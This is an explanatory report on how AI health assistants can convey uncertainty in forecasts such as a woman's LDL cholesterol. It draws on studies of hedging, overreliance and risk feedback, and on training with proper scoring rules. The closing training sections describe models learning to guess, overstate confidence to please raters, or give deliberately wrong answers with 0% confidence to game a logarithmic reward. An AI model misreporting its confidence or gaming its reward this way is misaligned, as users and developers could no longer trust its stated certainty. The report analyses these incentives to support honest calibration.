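People may want to know that a doctor is uncertain even if it worries them. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 111 members of the UK public two videos of the same consultation about headaches or a change in bowel habit. The doctor admitted being unsure of the diagnosis in one video and didn't mention it in the other. The open version raised worry by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale, but an estimated 64% of people would prefer it (95% interval 55% to 73%). It had no significant effect on trust. Participants were imagining themselves as patients, and about three-quarters had a degree.

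### Should everyone see the uncertainty?

Some researchers think patients should always see the uncertainty in a prediction, because a number without it is misleading. Banerji and colleagues, whom Riley and colleagues cite, titled their 2023 article "Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient". A representative of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant who had given a "70% chance of survival". The representative now wonders how reliable that figure was, and thinks knowing its range might have changed the treatment.

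Riley and colleagues don't want doctors to show every patient this uncertainty by default. They say some patients won't benefit from the detail, and they cite the international standards for patient decision aids, which recommend caution because such uncertainty can be upsetting and hard to understand. Cox and colleagues reply, in effect, that doctors are poor judges of who wants to know. If doctors guess, some patients will miss information they would have valued, and existing inequalities may grow.

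This dispute mostly concerns ranges around a risk, and a risk such as 30 in 100 already expresses uncertainty. The case for leaving out the range is much weaker for an LDL forecast of 137, because the number alone doesn't express any uncertainty.

A possible compromise is to show uncertainty when it could change a decision and provide the rest on request. The sarcoma representative suggested something similar by asking whether uncertainty matters when only one treatment is available. Riley and colleagues describe a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may decide against a biopsy whatever his true risk is, but if he is 40 and healthy, the possibility of a 10% risk might lead him to ask for more tests.

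The rule is harder to apply to the woman's LDL. If her doctor would change her treatment only at 190 or above, the range hardly matters, because the chance that her LDL will be that high is about one in a thousand. The range matters a great deal if her target is below 130, because the forecast of 137 suggests that she will miss the target, but she has about a one in three chance of meeting it.

The assistant often won't know her target. She will also decide what to do next when the result arrives, and if she expects 137 and gets 155, she may give up a diet that is working. So by this rule, showing the range is nearly always better for noisy biomarkers.

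The compromise works better for the finer details. The margin of 5 mg/dL on the trial's average effect widens her range by less than 1 mg/dL on each side, so the assistant can leave it for a follow-up question. But if she is deciding whether a strict diet is worth the effort, an average fall of 5 rather than 15 mg/dL could change her mind, so the assistant should mention the margin. The assistant also has to show that more detail is available, because people can't ask about uncertainty they don't know exists.

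### Six parts of a good answer

The experiments and the arithmetic suggest an order for the reply:

1. The expected value comes first, because a range without a central figure costs trust.
2. The range follows, with its probability and a few words on why it is so wide.
3. Next comes what would probably happen without the change. The woman's forecast is 13 below her last reading, but only 10 of that comes from the diet. The other 3 is regression to the mean.
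4. The assistant then says which parts of the evidence come from her and which from other people. Her own test mostly determines the starting level, while the effect of the diet comes from trials.
5. The main unknown should be specific. Here it is the ordinary variation in her next blood test.
6. The reply ends with what would narrow the range, if anything would.

Experiments support some parts of this sequence, but none of the studies above tested all of it. It is consistent with a recent proposal by Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (2026), that AI health summaries should make their data sources, dates and uncertainty clear so that a doctor can assess what a patient brings in. They say this still needs testing.

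### Three replies to the same question

The woman has asked what her next test will show if she starts the diet. An overconfident assistant might reply:

> Great choice! This diet will bring your LDL down from 150 to 137 in three months.

The number is the right forecast, but the sentence is wrong in two ways. It presents 137 as certain, although there is about a three in four chance that her result will differ from it by more than 5 mg/dL. It also attributes the whole fall of 13 mg/dL to the diet.

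A uselessly hedged reply avoids both errors by saying almost nothing:

> Everyone responds differently, and many factors affect cholesterol. Your LDL may go down, but it could also stay the same or go up. This is only an estimate, so please talk to your doctor.

No result could prove this reply wrong, and it would apply to anyone on any diet. The assistant has worked out a forecast and a range but gives her neither, so the reply isn't an estimate. It also uses the kind of vague caveat that, in the experiments, reduced trust the most.

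A good reply contains all six parts:

> On this diet, your next LDL reading will probably be around 137. For 9 in 10 people in your position, it would be between 109 and 166. The range is wide mainly because cholesterol readings vary from one test to the next. Without the diet, it would probably be around 147, since a single high reading tends to be followed by a slightly lower one. The starting point comes mostly from your own test, but the diet's effect is an average from trials in other people. One more test won't show whether the diet worked for you. A second test before you start, at least a few days after the first, would narrow the range a little.

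The woman can check this forecast against her next result, and she knows in advance that a reading of 155 would not be surprising. The text is about 120 words, much longer than the other two, so on a small screen the assistant could show it as far as the 147 and put the rest behind a visible link.

### Adapting the reply to the person

In *Achieving my vision of personal AI health assistants*, Reiter (2026) writes that assistants should adapt to people's literacy and avoid causing needless stress, but he has seen no studies of what people want based on their actual use of AI health apps. The 2024 review *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* found that none of its included studies tested how patients prefer to see their personal risk. The versions below therefore rest on evidence from other settings.

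For someone who struggles with numbers, the assistant can use small counts with the same total:

> This diet will probably lower your "bad" cholesterol a little. If 20 people with the same test result as you went on the diet, about 15 would get a lower number on their next test, and 5 would not. If they changed nothing, about 11 would still get a lower number, because results go up and down on their own. So you can't tell from one test whether the diet is working.

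This leaves out the 137 and the range but keeps the comparison, which is harder for the person to work out alone. Given the Dutch results, the assistant shouldn't assume that simplifying the numbers has solved the problem. It could ask her what she would conclude if her next test came back higher.

An anxious user needs the same facts, with more help in interpreting a disappointing result:

> Your next LDL reading on this diet will probably be around 137, a little lower than your last one. Anything from 109 to 166 wouldn't be surprising, because readings vary from test to test. About 1 in 4 people in your position would get 150 or more, even on the diet. One reading that high wouldn't mean the diet had failed. Your doctor can tell you which level matters for you.

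The reply calls a reading of 166 "unsurprising" because she could take "normal" to mean healthy. It keeps the range, since leaving it out would leave her unprepared for a high reading. Having information may also be less stressful than waiting for it. In *Psychological impact of providing women with personalised 10-year breast cancer risk estimates*, women who had received their estimates were less anxious than women still waiting for theirs, though slightly more worried about cancer. Only 36% of the women returned the questionnaires, so the study may have missed some who were badly upset.

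Some users will insist on a single number, and the assistant has one to give:

> 137. There's about an even chance that your result will be within 12 points of that.

If the assistant refused, it would be withholding something it knows, and a lecture on statistics wouldn't answer the request. The second sentence takes a few seconds to read and keeps the number from sounding guaranteed.

### When the forecast changes

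In the previous section, the woman's next test came back at 120, and her forecast for the following one fell from 137 to 128. She could misread this in two ways. According to the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, people tend to treat a revised probability as a sign of a trend, so she might expect the forecast to keep falling. Or she might compare 128 with her latest reading of 120 and conclude that her cholesterol is about to rise.

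The assistant can prevent both mistakes by explaining the revision: "Your last reading was lower than expected, partly by chance. The next one may be a little higher even if nothing has changed." Some evidence suggests people accept such changes. In *How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk*, a UK study from January 2026, women whose clinic had revised their risk were positive about being told and trusted the new figure. The study suggests this may have been because they already trusted the clinic, and a new app can't count on that trust.

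## How people act on an assistant's predictions

Even after a clear reply, the woman might start the diet, ignore the forecast, or skip her next blood test because she thinks she already knows the result. Reliance on a prediction is appropriate when people act on it as much as its accuracy warrants. Acting on it more than that is overreliance, and acting on it less is underreliance. Nearly all the experiments on reliance concern medical questions, diagnoses or general knowledge, not forecasts of people's own measurements.

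### Measuring reliance

When the advice is a number, researchers can ask for a person's estimate before and after she sees it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a woman first guesses that her LDL on a diet will be 120 mg/dL. The assistant forecasts 137, and she revises her guess to 133. She moved 13 of the 17 points between her first guess and the forecast, so her weight of advice is 13/17, or 0.76.

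Whether a weight of 0.76 is too high depends on how accurate she and the assistant are. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 30 mg/dL for guesses like hers and 17.4 mg/dL for the assistant's forecasts, and the two sets of errors are independent. The best weight on the forecast is then 30²/(30² + 17.4²), or 0.75, so her reliance is about right. If the standard deviation of the assistant's errors were actually 40 mg/dL, the best weight would be 0.36. She should then have revised her guess only to 126, and revising it to 133 would be overreliance.

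For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually measure reliance by whether people agree with the assistant. Accepting a wrong answer is a sign of overreliance, and rejecting a right one is a sign of underreliance. But people sometimes agree with an answer they would have reached anyway, so a study also needs a comparison group that never sees the assistant's answers.

Researchers can also measure whether people's confidence tracks their accuracy. One common measure is discrimination, which was used earlier for the cancer models. Here it means how often a person is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

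### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People are poor at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 122 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

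In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. People were more confident when the wording was more confident, as they should be. But longer explanations also made them more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The 120-word reply recommended in the previous section could have this effect too, so a developer should test whether users take its length as a sign of accuracy.

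Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They had no relevant expertise, and when they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

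For medical answers, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ran three experiments with about 100 people each. They took patients' questions from the telemedicine site HealthTap, along with the doctors' replies, and generated other replies with GPT-3, a much older model than today's. Four doctors rated the accuracy of the AI replies. In one experiment, participants didn't know who had written each reply:

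| Reply | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly, so accuracy had little effect on what people said they would do. However, the "low accuracy" replies included some that most of the doctors had rated "maybe" accurate, so not all of these replies were wrong. The doctors' replies were also an imperfect standard, since other physicians who rated replies without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, with no symptoms of their own and nothing at stake.

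### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on whether hedging reduces overreliance. The researchers asked 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and all but one group also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four were right and four wrong. In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." for one group and "It's not clear, but it seems..." for the other. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

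This table shows how often participants answered correctly:

| Group | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| AI, no hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 90% | 48% | 73% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 89% | 40% | 68% |

Without hedges, people accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers. First-person hedges reduced that to 52% and significantly improved overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that was not significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw hedges still did much worse than people without AI. People who saw answers without hedges drew on their own internet search for only 19% of their answers, compared with 93% for people without AI.

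First-person hedges also reduced people's desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant found the system so "non-committal" that they couldn't trust it. A developer who judges an assistant by how often people return to it would have a reason to remove the hedges, even though users did better with them.

How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words that introduce it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this with what Kim and colleagues describe as trivia questions. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". The effect was much smaller in the medical study, perhaps because each hedge there introduced a detailed answer with links, which could still persuade people.

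### Do hedges also reduce reliance on right answers?

When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within the first-person group, accuracy on hedged answers was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when the AI was right and about 8 points higher when it was wrong. With impersonal hedges, accuracy was about 12 points lower when the AI was right and 15 points higher when it was wrong. The table doesn't show the drop when the AI was right because it averages over hedged and unhedged answers. On those questions, the hedged groups did as well overall as the group without hedges.

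Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a share *p* of the time, the effect of hedging an answer at random, in percentage points, is roughly:

8 × (1 − *p*) − 3.5 × *p*

In the experiment *p* was 0.5, which gives a gain in accuracy of about 2 points. The gain falls to zero when *p* is about 0.7, and at 0.9 the hedges make people about 2 points less accurate. The inputs to this calculation come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, so 0.7 is only a rough guide. But adding a caveat to every answer clearly does more harm as assistants become more accurate.

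Hedges work better when they appear mainly on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people watched recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces according to a person's instructions. Participants who saw only the AI's usual messages, and not the board, accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and the researchers added hedges only to wrong placements, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones.

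No real assistant can identify in advance which of its answers are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, people followed the hedges but did not make better decisions. The model's uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors.

Other language models have a similar problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging was only a weak sign of error. Models' internal confidence is usually more informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that this confidence typically scores 0.70 to 0.85 at separating right from wrong answers to factual questions. Even so, the paper estimates that cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least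 certain answers would also discard more than half of its right ones.

A forecasting assistant can give a range instead of a hedge, but a range of the same width for everyone would not help people judge how much to rely on the prediction they get either.

### Scores, highlights and lists of things to check

Numerical confidence has not clearly worked better than words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave eight questions like those in Kim's experiment to 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. One group saw only the AI's answers. The other groups also saw either a single uncertainty score, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on words with lower model confidence.

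None of these displays significantly improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and 62% to 65% with them. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The diagram made people check less often. They clicked links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the plain group, and may have felt that the answers had already been checked. The model generated the scores, which were often too high for wrong answers, so better scores might still help.

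*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that picks out doubtful claims in a long answer, ranks them, explains how each might be wrong and suggests a way to verify it. Eighteen people used both this system and a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make up to five checks on each answer, which was a biography or an account of a historical event or scientific idea.

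With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct claims, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged correctly 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5%, but with so few people this difference was not significant. Some participants said they stopped reading unmarked text carefully, so they could have missed any error the system had not marked.

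The good reply in the previous section does something similar for the woman by suggesting a second blood test. The research on U-Lens suggests this could help her use her effort well, but not necessarily help her judge the forecast better.

### When good advice doesn't get through

People can also fail to benefit from an assistant that can give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

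When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and did worse at naming a condition.

Part of the problem was that users left out important facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of them. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, and many users didn't include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking the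 right suggestions.

Newer models may ask better questions, and an assistant connected to someone's medical records would already have some of the facts that these users left out. Neither improvement would help users pick the right suggestion, though. Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam-style tests nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. So OpenAI's figure of 99% for correct emergency referrals, mentioned in the first section, can't show how many users will go to hospital when they should.

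### How far this applies to personal forecasts

Most of these experiments used questions whose answers people could look up, and the hedges in Kim's experiment probably helped partly by prompting people to do so. In the first-person group, people searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The woman can't look up what her LDL will be in three months. A warning can help her only if she has something better to do than rely on the prediction, such as repeating the test or asking her doctor. Otherwise, like the participants in Steyvers's study, she may learn when to doubt the model but make no better decisions.

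A forecast is also not simply right or wrong, and the woman might see a reading of 155 as a failure even though it is within her range. This matters because people tend to give more weight to their experience with a model than to its stated confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted a model's advice more than its stated confidence did.

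Blood tests give people few results with which to judge an assistant's predictions. Suppose one assistant's 90% ranges contain 90% of results and another's contain only 60%. If results are independent, the first assistant has a 73% chance of its ranges containing three results in a row, and the second still has a 22% chance. Someone who tests every three months would need nine months to collect even this weak evidence.

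A forecast based on personal data may be more persuasive because it seems to be about the user rather than people in general. No published trial appears to have tested this by comparing how much people rely on accurate and inaccurate forecasts based on their own records. The closest study from 2026, *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs*, gave people a wearable device for four days, along with a WhatsApp chatbot that could discuss its readings. Their ratings of their trust in AI rose by 0.55 points, and so did their ratings of how well they understood health data. Self-reported behaviour change rose only from 2.90 to 3.00. The study had no randomised comparison group, and higher trust is an improvement only if the chatbot is reliable.

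The woman also has personal knowledge that bears on her forecast, unlike the participants in these experiments, who were asked about medical facts. She may know that she has never kept to a diet for more than a month. That could protect her from overreliance if the assistant explains that its forecast assumes she will follow the diet.

### Does knowing a risk change what people do?

Trials that told people their risk of disease are the closest evidence on whether personal forecasts motivate people to eat better or exercise, and the results are mostly discouraging. In *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, researchers gave 569 healthy middle-aged adults in England standard lifestyle advice and randomly chose some to also receive an estimate of their diabetes risk, based either on their genes or on other personal characteristics. After eight weeks,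 neither estimate had significantly changed objectively measured physical activity.

The review *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* combined six studies of physical activity with 1,704 people. Genetic risk estimates changed activity by an average of −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.14 to 0.07), which rules out all but a very small benefit. People who seek out such information don't seem to respond much either. *Paving the way to better population health through personalised nutrition* describes more than 1,900 employees of health and technology companies who bought a genetic test. About six months later, the results had not changed their fat intake, exercise or anxiety.

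The results for diet are more mixed. Another review, *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders*, found differences in what people said they ate in three clinical studies but not in two others. The clearest benefit came from a web-based trial of 1,269 Europeans, in which people who received genetic information scored 1.4 points higher on a healthy eating index than the control group. This appears to be the Food4Me trial described earlier, in which advice based partly on genes did no better than advice based only on what people ate. If so, the personal advice probably helped more than the genetic risk did.

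A forecast such as "about 137 on this diet, about 147 without it" differs from these risk estimates because it covers the next few months and shows what a particular change might achieve. That could make it more motivating, or it could show the woman that the likely benefit is smaller than she had hoped. We can't tell which from the trials, because they tested a different kind of information. They do suggest that an assistant shouldn't rely on a number alone to change someone's habits. *Changes in anxiety and depression levels and meat intake*, a randomised trial in healthy young adults, found no favourable change in diet among people who believed their genetic risk was high, and it recommends more active support from health professionals.

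### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can affect the body even if habits stay the same. Bradley Turnwald and colleagues at Stanford tested people's genes, then randomly told them they had either a high-risk or a protective version of a gene, regardless of the real result. Participants did an exercise test or ate a meal about a week before hearing this news and repeated it afterward, so the researchers could compare their responses.

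People told that a gene made them feel full easily felt fuller after the same meal and produced two and a half times as much of a fullness hormone, according to Stanford News (2018). Those told they were prone to obesity showed little or no change. In an exercise experiment with 116 participants, people told that they responded poorly to exercise had reduced lung capacity and gave up sooner on the treadmill. Turnwald told Vice, in *Just Hearing the Results of a DNA Test*, that what people were told affected their fullness more than their genes did.

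The participants believed the false result for only an hour before the researchers told them the truth (Medical Xpress, 2018). So the experiment doesn't show that the effects last, and it didn't test cholesterol or a forecast with a range. But an assistant that tells someone "your body responds poorly to exercise" gives much the same message as the researchers did, and the person may believe it for years.

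Such a message could also look accurate only because people acted on it. Suppose a diet lowers LDL by 10 mg/dL in everyone who follows it and does nothing for anyone who gives up. An assistant chooses half its users at random and tells them they will respond poorly. If 60% of them give up, their LDL falls by an average of 4 mg/dL. If only 20% of the other users give up, theirs falls by an average of 8 mg/dL. The predictions would look correct in the assistant's records, although it had made them at random. The trials of risk feedback suggest that real effects on behaviour are usually much smaller than this, but a developer couldn't tell from the records alone whether the message had caused the difference.

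A forecast can also turn out wrong because the person acted on it. If an assistant forecasts an LDL of 190 and the person sees a doctor and starts a statin, the next reading may be 120. The forecast will count as a large error, even though it was a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without treatment and may have helped the person a great deal. To separate a forecast's accuracy from its influence, a developer could record forecasts for everyone in a study but, with their consent, delay showing them to a randomly chosen group. Delaying a forecast would be unethical if it pointed to an urgent problem, but reasonable for most predictions about a change of diet.

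## Training an assistant to state its uncertainty honestly

Hedges help people most when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, and a range helps only if its width matches the real error. A language model won't learn to hedge or set ranges this way by default, because most of its training rewards other things. Developers can change what the training rewards, and several methods have improved calibration on factual questions and clinical risks. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on forecasts of people's own biomarkers.

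### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2026 version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes the model being truthful about what it is uncertain about. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

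An earlier version from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) is more detailed. Under its rules, a model should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does, and should be more explicit when a wrong answer could cause serious harm. It lists predictions of the future among the causes of uncertainty. It also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

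That order seems sensible, but when a model should hedge also depends on how many points each outcome earns. Suppose the five outcomes earn 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average if the model states it confidently and 0.2 if it hedges. Below 50%, giving no answer is best, so a model trained on these points would never gain by hedging. If a confident wrong answer lost 4 points instead of 2, hedging would be best whenever the chance of being right was between 50% and 75%.

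In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also told models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages and intervals unless a user or developer asked for them. This is a poor default for health forecasts, since vague caveats reduced trust more than ranges did in the experiments described earlier. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance in the 2026 update, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A developer who wants ranges should therefore request them explicitly. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new examples because many have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which in health forecasting include an anxious user who wants one reassuring number.

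Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says explicitly that Claude should be calibrated. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The document also discourages deliberate vagueness, which would rule out the uselessly hedged reply about the woman's LDL.

Both documents describe a goal. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America.

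### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces plausible but false statements to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage should teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on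 average than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 70 of 100 questions. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while Model B guesses and gets 6 of them right. On a test that counts only correct answers, B scores 76 and A scores 70, although B gave 24 wrong answers and A gave none. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the field's main tests are scored, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would leave the larger incentive to guess in place.

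One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so B's score falls from 76 to 4 while A's stays at 70.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also argues that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. The medical experiment on hedging suggests how this could happen, since participants were less keen to use the system that used the phrase "I'm not sure", even though they made better decisions with it. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings reduces some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories.

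OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows the combined effect of this second stage. The model's probabilities on a set of multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by an average of less than 1 percentage point before the stage and about 7 points after it.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tests models on very hard academic questions and has them state their confidence as a percentage. The models tested in early 2025 got most of the questions wrong but were still highly confident, with a typical gap of more than 70 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy. The test exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models had failed, but a calibrated model would have given lower confidence on such hard questions.

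As the previous section showed, verbal hedges are not much better. Models' internal confidence is usually more informative, so models have some usable information that users don't see.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how closely its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations, and another model grades each reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover the whole Spec, from style to safety, and OpenAI warns against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Grading the reply alone can show whether a model hedged, but checking whether things the model called 80% likely happen 80% of the time requires data on outcomes.

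### Scores that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what it believes. The best-known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, its expected score is:

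*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if *p* = *q*. The woman whose LDL test read 150 mg/dL has a 77% chance of a lower reading on the diet. Reporting 77% gives an expected score of 0.177. An overconfident report of 95% raises it to 0.210, and an overcautious report of 50% raises it to 0.250.

Scoring by the absolute difference instead of its square would destroy this property. For an event with a 77% chance, a forecast of 77% would score 0.354 on average, and a forecast of 100% would score a better (lower) 0.230. The best strategy would be to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

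For a range, the interval score does the same job. With a permitted miss rate of *α*, it is:

width of the range + (2/*α*) × distance by which the result misses it

A 90% range has an *α* of 0.1, so each mg/dL outside it costs 20 points. If the woman's result is 152, a range from 130 to 145 scores 15 + 20 × 7 = 155. The honest range from 109 to 166 contains the result and scores its width, 57. But if the result is 140, the narrow range scores 15 and beats the honest one. A single result can therefore reward overconfidence, and only the average over many forecasts is informative. This table gives that average for five ranges, if her forecast really has an error with a standard deviation (SD) of 17.4:

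| Range described as "90%" | Chance it contains the result | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 to 145 | 33% | 168 |
| 115 to 160 | 80% | 77 |
| 109 to 166 | 90% | 72 |
| 92 to 182 | 99% | 91 |
| 77 to 197 | 99.9% | 120 |

The interval score is the pinball loss from the section on working out a range, summed over the two limits and multiplied by 20, so the best range leaves out 5% of results at each end.

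The scoring rule encourages honest probabilities only if nothing else in the reward depends on stated confidence. Suppose a developer combines the Brier score with ratings from users who modestly prefer confident answers, so that the ratings' contribution to the reward rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 as stated confidence rises from 0 to 100%. For any estimate up to 90%, the model would then maximize its expected reward by stating a probability 10 percentage points above its actual estimate, such as 87% instead of 77%.

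A proper score also rewards honest reporting of a wrong estimate. If a model estimates the SD as 10 when it is 17.4, it will give a range that is too narrow, because that range has the best expected score under its estimate. Repeated scoring can correct the estimate if it covers enough outcomes.

### Training with a calibration reward

Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Mehul Damani and colleagues added a calibration term to the usual reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how it might be wrong and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is:

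1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model's average score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when it gives its confidence as 100%, and 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 when it gives 60%. In general, an honest model scores *p*² on average for an answer with probability *p* of being right, so finding an answer that is more likely to be right still raises its score.

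Damani and colleagues trained a small language model on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 63% correctly and had an average calibration error of 37 percentage points, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by claiming certainty every time. With the new reward, it answered 62% correctly and its calibration error fell to 3 points.

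*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, in which an answer given with confidence *p* earns log *p* if it is right and log(1 − *p*) if it is wrong. The penalty for false certainty is unlimited, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. The difference matters for rare events. Telling someone with an 8% risk of a heart attack that the risk is zero adds only 0.0064 to the expected Brier score but makes the expected logarithmic penalty infinite, so developers usually cap it. Training with the logarithmic score improved the model's calibration, including on tasks it had not trained on.

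With the logarithmic score, a model could learn to give answers it knows are wrong and state 0% confidence in them. Such an answer scores log 1, or zero, which is the best possible score. An answer with an honest 50% confidence scores −0.69, and adding a full point for each right answer raises the average only to −0.19. The developer can prevent the model from learning to answer wrongly on purpose by training the confidence statement separately from the answer.

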